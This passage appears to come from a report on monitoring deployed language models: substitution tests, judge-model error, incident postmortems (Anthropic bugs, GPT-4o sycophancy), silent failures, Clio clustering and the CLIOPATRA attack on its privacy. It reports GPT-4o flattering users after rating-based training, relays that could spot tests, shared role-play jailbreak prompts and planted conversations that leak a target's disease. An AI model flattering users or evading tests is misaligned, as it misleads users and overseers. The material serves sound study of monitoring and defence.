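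In tests on nine open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year with hourly checks. Model equality testing, at a temperature of zero, reached only 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67. B3IT still had an AUC of 0.87 when the only change was a single step of fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues found border prompts on up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They could not use the method on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed one of these in its public changelog, where it reported redirecting a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Their rule for identifying a lasting change required at least four days on each side of it, so it would have missed a brief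 fault.

### Checking a reseller

Some customers buy model access through a relay, a company that forwards requests to other companies' models. A dishonest relay can charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one, so the customer needs to know which model it is getting, even if that model never changes.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the pattern of choices can identify them. The test uses five such prompts, with 250 requests in total, and compares the answers with those from a trusted endpoint. The paper estimates the cost of an audit for four models at $0.003 to $0.048, excluding the cost of collecting the trusted answers.

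Substitution is harder to detect if the relay swaps the model only some of the time. Suppose the real model picks 7 in 80% of its answers and the substitute does so in 20%. If the relay sends one request in ten to the substitute, the customer will see 7 in 74% of answers. The method can estimate which substitute the relay uses and how often, if stored answers from the possible substitutes are available, but Miao and colleagues tested this only in simulations. They also found that changing a setting or system prompt could make some models fail the test without any substitution.

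Other tests rely on features that such settings might affect less. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, including ones it consistently gets wrong. It detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. Of 28 deployed endpoints, 7 did not match their references. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model calls, because small changes to the prompt rarely affect this choice.

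### Did quality fall?

None of these tests shows that a model has become worse. The customer needs questions with known answers to show that. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get the most information from such questions by comparing the two versions question by question.

Suppose the old model got 800 of 1,000 questions right and the new one gets 780 of the same questions right. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong help show which is better. Let b be the number that went from right to wrong and c the number that went from wrong to right. If the new model is no worse overall, each of these changes is equally likely to go either way. With b = 40 and c = 20, the chance of at least 40 changes for the worse is about 0.7%. With b = 110 and c = 90, the fall in accuracy is the same, but the chance of at least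 110 changes for the worse is about 9%. Treating the scores as two separate samples ignores this pairing and gives a difference of only about 1.1 standard errors in both cases, which is unremarkable.

Kübler and colleagues used up to 25,282 benchmark questions to test quantized and otherwise modified versions of open models. They report that the method can detect an accuracy loss of only 0.3 percentage points in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but the evidence for this is modest. They combined the benchmarks in three ways, which gave p-values of 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%, and counted a loss as significant if any p-value was below 5%. This rule could raise a false alarm up to 15% of the time. The evidence was much stronger for a loss of 0.79 points in a smaller model, with a p-value of about 0.002%.

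They also reran an unmodified model with different software and on different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of its scored answers flipped, with no significant loss of accuracy. One quantized version flipped 8.7% of them and was no less accurate, while another flipped 9.0% and was clearly worse. The number of changed answers is therefore a poor measure of harm.

The test needs a large set of questions when the loss is small. The paper's formula implies that detecting a two-point loss 80% of the time takes about 1,500 questions if 10% of answers flip. Detecting a 0.3-point loss as reliably takes about 27,000 if 4% flip. The lender can save money by leaving out questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. It must also have saved the old model's graded answers, because it may not be able to query that model after the provider replaces it.

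### Did it fall for this customer's task?

A model can improve on general benchmarks and still get worse at a specific task, such as reading payslips. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that customers write down what their application requires, group test prompts by the kind of failure they test for, and set a separate pass mark for each group, so that a good average is not enough to pass. In their example of a coding assistant, at least 95% of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and no code may fail a security test.

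Chishti and colleagues ran a small trial with 25 prompts, running each three to five times and collecting answers by hand from several Claude models. Authentication and database code stayed fairly stable across versions, while structured output changed more often. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. They suggest that a silent infrastructure change caused the failure, but ordinary randomness could also explain it, since they saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another.

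The lender could collect a few hundred payslips for which staff have checked the annual income, and score the format and the number separately. Even with no failures, it needs about 300 independent tests to rule out a format failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. If the tests do find a problem, the lender can adjust its prompt, switch to another model or send payslips to staff until it has a fix. The lender can run the tests before adopting a new version if the provider lets customers choose when to switch, but only afterwards if the provider updates the model silently.

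### Limits of fixed prompts

A provider that recognises test queries could treat them differently from other requests. Miao and colleagues point out that a relay could send suspected tests to the advertised model and ordinary requests to a cheaper one, so the results would not reflect what customers receive. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues reply that this could leave inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught doing it would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

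Tests are harder to recognise if the customer uses realistic prompts and replaces them periodically. However, a new prompt has no history to compare with, so the customer has to run the old and new sets side by side for a while. The customer also needs new prompts, with the same lack of history, after a real change, because border prompts for one model are seldom border prompts for another.

A small set of prompts can also miss a problem that affects only some requests. Infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, as Chauvin and colleagues note in the B3IT paper. An endpoint may treat requests differently depending on their length, the customer's service tier or how busy the servers are. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used model equality testing to check unofficial resellers, warns that passing the test does not guarantee that a reseller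 is honest, because the test covers only the samples it examined.

Stronger proof requires help from the provider. Cryptographic methods can show that a particular model produced a particular answer, but Chauvin and colleagues report that one such method takes several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Another method needs less computation, but the provider still has to agree to run it.

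## Grading live outputs and listening to users

Fixed test prompts cover only the requests someone thought to include, so a company also needs to check the answers its customers receive. Suppose the lender adds a chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day about loans. The lender can have people or a judge model grade some of the answers, and it can look at how customers react.

### Sampling answers for people to read

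If staff can read 100 answers a day and want to know the failure rate, they should choose the answers at random. If 2% of answers are wrong, they will find an average of two a day and none on about 13% of days.

They would find more errors by reading conversations that led to a complaint, but those conversations are not typical. The lender can combine both kinds if it weights them by how common they are. Suppose 200 conversations led to a complaint and 9,800 did not, and staff read 50 of each. If they find 20 errors in the first group and one in the second, the estimated failure rate is

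(200 × 40% + 9,800 × 2%) / 10,000 = 2.8%

Pooling the 100 answers without weights would give 21%. The weighted figure is still very uncertain, because most of it comes from the single error in the second group.

Human reviewers also miss defects. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people independently labeled 80 conversations between simulated customers and an agent that takes coffee orders. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 conversations flagged by both. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on, one reviewer had missed a real defect.

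### How a judge model distorts the failure rate

A judge model can grade far more answers than staff can read, but it also makes errors. Here, its sensitivity is the share of bad answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that both affect the reported failure rate, in the same way as they affected the share of loan applications that the lender's model flagged.

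*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 when the model judged whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. If the lender's judge were equally good at spotting wrong answers, a true failure rate of 2% would appear as 4.9%, and nearly two-thirds of the flagged answers would be correct. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the reported rate would rise by only about a third, to 6.6%. The judge would understate high failure rates, so a true rate of 30% would appear as 28%.

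The lender can correct for this in the same way as it did when estimating the default rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have labelled, and reporting a confidence interval with the corrected rate.

The interval can be very wide. GPT-5.4's specificity of 96.8% comes from 94 cases, three of which it got wrong, so its true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. For a reported failure rate of 4.9%, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from below zero to about 4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a weak judge can make the interval much wider.

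A judge may also be better at grading some kinds of answer than others. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether items that language models recommended existed in a catalogue. The judge's error rate was 2.3% for the film catalogue MovieLens, 7.5% for Yelp and 21.8% for Amazon. So if the lender's customers started asking a different mix of questions, the reported failure rate could change even if the chatbot stayed the same.

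Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the reported rate. The same judge wrongly flagged 8 items and missed 16, so its reported rate was off by only 4 percentage points despite 24 errors. A judge like this could give the lender a roughly correct failure rate but still be too unreliable for deciding which customers should get a corrected answer.

### A quality gate that flagged nothing

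The coffee-ordering agent had its own judge, which scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies. A separate pass/fail check, called a gate, was supposed to stop faulty versions. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in one batch of 100 conversations, but the gate flagged none of those conversations.

Many of the defects were visible only across several messages. In one test conversation, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy after filling the cart, then asked the agent to confirm the order anyway. To grade the agent's response, a judge has to compare the allergy with what is already in the cart, and it could miss a conflict if it looked only at the last reply.

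However, the gate's poor record is weak evidence about the judge, because the gate didn't use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule. In 125 of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or with confirming the order, and the judge marked 113 of them as brand voice faults because it had no more suitable category.

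Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the defects but the software discarded its observations. However, they did not measure how many of the 125 notes were correct. The judge reported a suspected bug in 57% of conversations, while the two people who labelled 80 conversations found defects in only 11% and 19% of them, so many of the notes may have been false alarms. The study covers only one agent, and its simulated conversations deliberately included many difficult cases.

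### Ratings, retries and complaints

Ratings come only from customers who choose to leave them. Suppose 10% of the chatbot's answers disappoint the customer, and 5% of disappointed customers leave a rating, compared with 1% of satisfied ones. Then 36% of ratings will be negative. If the lender redesigns the page and satisfied customers become twice as likely to leave a rating, the negative share will fall to 22%, even though the answers have not improved.

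A rating also measures whether the customer liked the answer, so someone who is wrongly told that a missed payment has no consequences may rate that answer highly.

Customers often retry, by asking for a new answer or rephrasing the question, because the first answer was poor. The log records retries without any effort from the customer. But the count includes people who retry out of curiosity and misses people who give up or believe a wrong answer.

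Unlike ratings, complaints can explain what went wrong, but they are much less useful for estimating how often it happens. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied problems that Reddit users reported with seven chatbots. The researchers collected 28,058 posts and 348,231 comments, and kept 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments after filtering. A language model sorted the problems into seven categories, with 87% accuracy on a sample of 200 that people had labelled. Problems with validity and reliability were the most common. But the researchers collected top-ranking posts, so a complaint's popularity affected whether they saw it, and they had no count of the conversations that went well.

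### Staged releases

A company can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it to a small share of users first. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to the old or new version, so a difference in results between the two groups is unlikely to come from the kind of people in each.

A small trial can miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one session in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that it won't occur in a trial of 1,000 sessions. A fault that needs unusual conditions, such as heavy traffic or a long pause in a conversation, may not appear until the full release. The company also has to decide what to compare between the groups, and if it compares ratings, the test will have the same biases as the ratings.

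### Three bugs in Anthropic's servers

In August 2025, users began to report that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, traced the reports to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem more common, and it reached 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.
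- From 25 August, a misconfiguration occasionally caused models to produce characters that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese in reply to an English question. Anthropic reversed it on 2 September.
- An update on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates) exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. Sometimes the software then ignored the most likely next token. Anthropic reversed the update for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September.

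Users noticed the problems before Anthropic did. The company could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late August. It deployed a fix for the first bug on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared, and took another two weeks to install it on every platform. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident report on its status page, says detailed user reports helped identify and isolate the bugs.

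The complaints were confusing because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had one bad answer after another while others had no trouble. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy controls also restricted engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. This made the bugs harder to reproduce. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the traffic.

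A simple check for unexpected characters would probably have caught the second bug, and Anthropic has since added such tests to its deployment process. The first bug was harder to detect. If 5% of answers are normally poor and the bug added 0.8 percentage points, a monitor would need about 12,500 graded answers from before the bug and the same number from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. For a rise of 16 points, it would need fewer than 100 from each period.

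A provider with millions of users could grade that many answers, but a slight change in the judge's error rate could look the same as a rise of 0.8 points. The real rise may also have been smaller, since not every misdirected request produced a poor answer. Anthropic could check more directly, without grading, by using its server records to count the short requests that reached the long-input servers, but customers have no access to those records.

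Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that more reliably separate working systems from broken ones. It also planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers and to build tools for investigating feedback without compromising privacy.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Seven months later, Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, again identified three causes:

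| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April | Answers seemed less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle period | 26 March | 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to write shorter replies | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code |

All three were changes to the tool around the model. They did not affect the API, which other companies' software uses to query the models, so a customer who sent canary prompts to the API would have found nothing wrong.

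Anthropic made the first change deliberately, because long reasoning could make the tool appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Anthropic told users about the change inside the product, but they soon began to complain that Claude Code felt less capable, and it restored the higher setting after 34 days. Measuring quality more accurately might not have changed the original decision, since the company already knew quality would drop somewhat and had misjudged how much users would mind.

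The second change contained a bug. If a session had been idle for over an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once. Instead, it did so on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce internally. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

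Idle sessions may be routine for some customers, although Anthropic called them a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) describes having 11 idle sessions open and estimates that he spends more time in such sessions than in new ones. A test suite of short, fresh sessions would never trigger the bug.

The third change told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and normally at most 100 in a final reply. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. Anthropic later investigated by removing lines from the instructions one at a time and running a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. If that means three percentage points, and we assume that 10% of answers flip between right and wrong, a question-by-question comparison of the two versions would need roughly 870 questions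 to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

Users again provided the first evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become more likely to start editing code without researching the problem first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms match the causes Anthropic identified.

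Her audit suggests that monitoring tool calls could have revealed the second bug earlier, particularly by comparing sessions before and after an idle period. Operational data might also have helped, because the repeated deletions kept the system from reusing stored work. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually quickly.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the security company Veracode found vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks done by Claude Opus 4.7 and 51% of those done by Opus 4.1. These figures are weaker evidence because they compare two models and do not show whether Claude Code got worse in March. Nolan also reports that Anthropic implied in its early statements that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The company had users' complaints but took weeks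 to establish what they meant.

Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the same version of Claude Code as customers and to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt with a broad set of evaluations. It will also release changes gradually if they might reduce the model's intelligence.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

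OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing a model update. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and they did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process, and it released the update because of the positive results from users.

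The ratings favoured sycophancy because people often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train the update. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The A/B test used the same kind of ratings, along with usage patterns and users' preferences between answers, so OpenAI was judging the update partly by a measure it had trained the model to satisfy. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

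Expert testers gave the first warning before release. Afterwards, OpenAI watched early usage, user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

Collecting more ratings would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. It needed a direct test of sycophancy, such as asking the same question twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions, and counting how often the model agrees with both. Even so, someone would have had to think of the test and give its result more weight than the A/B test's. OpenAI says it will add sycophancy evaluations and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good.

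### How common are silent failures?

In all three cases the automated checks raised no alarm, which makes them silent failures. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports that 53% of verifiable public AI incidents are silent, but the evidence for this figure is weak. Bajaj, an independent researcher, chose 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company reports and similar sources, and 19 of them were silent. Such sources favour serious incidents. They also include the inquiry into the UK Post Office's Horizon system, which was conventional accounting software rather than AI.

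Bajaj also decided which incidents counted as silent. Five of the 19 silent incidents belong to a class of evaluation failures that is silent by definition, and without that class the figure is 14 of 31, or 45%. A second rater, who had written one of the studies that the paper builds on, classified 20 incidents by type of failure and agreed with Bajaj on all of them, but did not rate whether they were silent. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the original figure of 19 of 36 would run from about 37% to 68%.

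Pandey and Singh (2026) argue in *Failure Atlas* that the most severe failures in AI gateways, which route requests to several providers, are silent. They catalogue only five failures, two of them silent. In one of the silent failures, two requests updated the same conversation at once, and the second erased what the first had added. The system reported success each time, but the model answered from an incomplete history. Pandey and Singh found this failure in their own tests, which they had designed to look for lost context. They included no failures of model behaviour because they could not document any well enough.

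*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes one system, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. Between April and June 2026, it had 22 silent incidents, which lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. A person discovered about 70% of them by noticing something wrong in the assistant's messages. Nearly all of the system's 4,286 automated tests kept passing.

In one incident, a technical fault filled a data file with error messages. A language model that was supposed to find connections between about 290 stored notes mistook the messages for content and wrote about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened. Another failure lasted 60 days. The operating system had blocked a backup drive and also the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the software recorded as normal.

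Wu operates the system and classified the incidents with the help of an AI model, without independent raters. He included only failures that had escaped the automated checks, so the study cannot show what share of all failures those checks miss. It also leaves out any silent failure that nobody has discovered. Wu also examined 15 of the incidents to see whether the system's audits could have prevented them. The audits in place beforehand would have fully prevented none, but with the checks added afterwards, they would at least partly block a repeat of 13.

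A follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), describes an attempt to automate the human reader's work with fixed checks followed by a judge model. By then the collection had grown to 24 incidents, 16 of which had produced no faulty text for the monitor to read. Some of those 16 involved jobs that had never been deployed. During development, the monitor had ten silent failures, including one that contaminated its own evidence file, and it twice attributed nonexistent faults to a working safeguard.

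## Finding patterns across many conversations

Usage analytics is the search for patterns across many conversations, which grading answers one at a time can miss. Suppose that in one week, 40 of the lender's customers ask the chatbot whether they owe a fee mentioned in a text message. The chatbot answers each of them correctly, so neither staff nor a judge model flags a problem. Together, though, the 40 conversations suggest that someone is sending fake messages in the lender's name.

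*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns across many conversations. The system uses language models to read the conversations and normally shows analysts only descriptions of groups of them, so that staff don't have to read millions of private conversations.

### How Clio groups conversations

Clio works in six steps:

1. A small language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for. Each answer is called a facet. The model has instructions to leave out names and other identifying details. Ordinary software computes simpler facets, such as the number of messages.
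2. An encoder turns each description of a request into an embedding of 768 numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It starts with k centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats the process until the clusters settle.
4. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
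5. A larger model names and describes each remaining cluster after reading 50 facets from inside it and the 50 nearest ones outside it. Another model call rates the description's privacy from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes clusters rated 1 or 2.
6. The larger model groups the clusters into broader categories. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 categories at the top and one level in between, the middle level has about 100.

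Anthropic keeps k secret because disclosing it could reveal how much coordinated activity can take place before that activity forms its own cluster. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, so the lender could analyse a day's 10,000 conversations for about $5.

Clio's groupings were tested on 19,476 conversations that Claude wrote on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about harmful topics, partly because Claude was evasive about them. This test was easier than real use because Clio received the list of correct topics and only had to match its clusters to them. Human reviewers who checked real conversations judged 96% of 200 facets accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster did not clearly belong there.

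These figures apply only to topic clusters. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing them for clusters about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which the original study did not validate.

Tamkin and colleagues also measured how much private information remained after each step. The privacy-rating model gave a 1 or 2 to about 10% of 5,000 raw conversations and about 1.5% of the facets. None of the final cluster descriptions scored below 4. The rating model correctly rated about 98% of 1,237 test examples.

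### Spam accounts and classifier errors

One large cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts belonged to an automated spam network, and Anthropic banned them. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Clio groups requests by meaning, so it caught several attempts that a search for identical text would have missed.

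For safety work, Anthropic does not apply the minimum cluster size or the privacy rating, and a few authorised staff can trace a cluster to individual accounts. Staff review the conversations in a suspicious cluster, and Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts for appearing in one.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for errors in Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. A language model gave each of 500,000 conversations a concern score from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation between the two was 0.71.

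Clusters with many flags but low concern scores pointed to false alarms. They included requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures. In other clusters, the classifiers missed conversations that the scoring model rated as harmful. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Users in the missed conversations didn't necessarily get harmful content, since Claude may have refused.

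This comparison treats the concern scores as correct. On 200 conversations, the scores agreed well but not perfectly with human ratings (rank correlation 0.84). If the classifiers and the scoring model both miss some kind of harm, its cluster will look harmless on both measures.

### Signals from accounts

A provider can also see how many requests an account sends, when it sends them, and whether other accounts send nearly the same text. If 200 accounts each send five requests a day, none of them stands out. But if all 1,000 requests arrive within a few minutes and follow the same template, one operator probably controls the accounts.

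Such signals can have innocent explanations, such as a class working on the same homework. In an audit for Anthropic, researchers at Imperial College London linked one Clio cluster to a popular open-source tool because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the tool. That shared wording could have made unrelated users of the tool look like a network.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop (2026) lists the seven areas of harm as cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons development, and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. One case was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused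 for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic also accused Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. Anthropic says it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and staff investigations had identified the accounts. Anthropic concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how they orchestrate their work rather than in technical skill. A monitor is more likely to detect that difference from an account's whole history than from a single request. The study included only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it doesn't show how much misuse Anthropic missed.

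### Counting expected uses and finding unexpected ones

A team using a classifier chooses the categories in advance and counts the conversations in each. If the lender has a category for questions about fees, its classifier would probably count the 40 questions about fake messages there, among hundreds of ordinary fee questions. Clustering might group those 40 separately, even though nobody at the lender had thought to look for them.

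A classifier is better than clustering for measuring how common something is, because its categories stay the same from month to month. Two runs of Clio on the same data produce different clusters, and one topic may be split between several. Anthropic therefore recommends using classifiers to measure prevalence and clusters to understand what each category contains.

The two methods also work together. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used a model to select conversations about politics and voting, then clustered them to look for unexpected harms. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, and its rules prohibit this.

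Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to study conversations with OpenAI's chatbot in *How People Use ChatGPT*. The sample was 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, and ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time. Nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing, while a relatively small share were about programming. Chatterji and colleagues found that writing was the most common work-related use, but that messages unrelated to work grew faster than work-related ones.

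Chatterji and colleagues also report that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Early users were disproportionately male, but the gender gap later narrowed dramatically. Growth was faster in lower-income countries. Duke Fuqua's *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* adds that adults under 26 sent nearly half of all messages.

Claude's users were different. In a sample of one million Claude conversations from October 2024, web and mobile app development was the largest category, at over 10%. Results from one chatbot may therefore not apply to another.

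Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT provides economic value by supporting decisions. Their usage data show that people often ask for such help, which suggests they find it useful. The data don't show whether people made better decisions as a result, and measuring such effects on users requires other kinds of evidence.

### What the categories leave out

Someone who asks how phishing emails work may be training staff to recognise them or planning to send some, and the conversation may look the same in both cases. Tamkin and colleagues note that users can also misrepresent their purpose or split a harmful project across several companies' models.

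The minimum cluster size hides rare events. With a minimum of 50 conversations, Clio would drop the lender's 40 questions about fake messages unless they were grouped into a larger, vaguer cluster. A lower minimum would reveal more such patterns but make it easier to identify the people in them. Even with no minimum, one conversation does not form a pattern, so clustering is a poor way to find a single case of extreme misuse.

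The published results also leave out most business use. The Clio study excluded Anthropic's business customers. So did a pilot in which researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies, each using about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), which reports on the pilot, says a poorly worded question can produce misleading categories. Such errors are hard to notice because nobody reads the underlying conversations. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had distorted them.

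A model will usually give an answer even if the conversation offers no basis for one. Anthropic gives the example of asking a model for each user's attitude to running. The model might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. Similarly, if the model must say what Claude did wrong and can't answer "nothing", every conversation will appear to contain a fault.

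The instructions for naming clusters slightly favour names that clearly describe harm. For example, a cluster of ordinary legal guidance may get the name "uncredentialed legal advice". This makes problems easier to find but can make them seem more serious than they are.

### Can a cluster description expose someone?

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested Clio's privacy protections against an outside attacker who can open accounts, talk to the AI assistant and read the published cluster descriptions. The attacker knows how Clio works, along with the target's age, gender and at least one symptom. To find out which of 47 diseases appears in the target's medical history, the attacker plants conversations meant to make a published description reveal it.

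The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, using 100 invented medical conversations and 1,000 real ones from WildChat. When Clio ran on Claude models, an attacker who knew one symptom named the right disease for 39% of targets, including guesses made when Clio's descriptions didn't help. An informed guess without Clio's output was right for 22%. A more cautious attack gave an answer for 17% of targets and was right every time. The paper's headline figure of "up to 65%" comes from the cautious attack on a version of Clio that used Qwen models.

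Larger samples offered more protection. With five known symptoms and Claude models, the cautious attack succeeded for 26% of targets in samples of 1,000 conversations, 8% in samples of 10,000 and 2% in samples of 100,000. The 2% figure represents only two successful attacks, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 7%.

Across four families of models, the attack extracted the disease from 163 cluster descriptions, and Clio's privacy-rating model flagged none of them. This doesn't contradict the rating model's 98% accuracy in the earlier test, because that test used examples with inserted names, addresses and similar details. An attacker who already knows some details about a person can identify them from an age, a gender and a disease, even though most readers couldn't.

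Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk and described measures it was exploring. In an appendix published in August 2026, Anthropic argues that planting conversations is possible but too difficult to be worthwhile. Anthropic publishes the sampling period only after a study, and the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling, form a large enough cluster and pass automated and human review. Sampling is a particularly strong protection. If a study uses one conversation in 100, each planted conversation has a 99% chance of being left out, however many the attacker plants.

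The Imperial College researchers could not identify users from the pilot's published clusters in two weeks of trying. But Annamalai and colleagues object that neither this audit nor Anthropic's analysis rules out their attack, in which an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, knows a study's design in advance and plants conversations to match it. Anthropic had considered dishonest researchers and planted conversations, but as separate threats. Annamalai and colleagues also cite Anthropic's September misuse report as evidence that malicious users routinely send very large numbers of conversations.

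Differential privacy offers a formal guarantee. It adds randomness to a system so that, for any set S of possible outputs,

P(output in S with your conversation) ≤ e^ε · P(output in S without it) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. At ε = 1, including your conversation in the data can make an output at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ.

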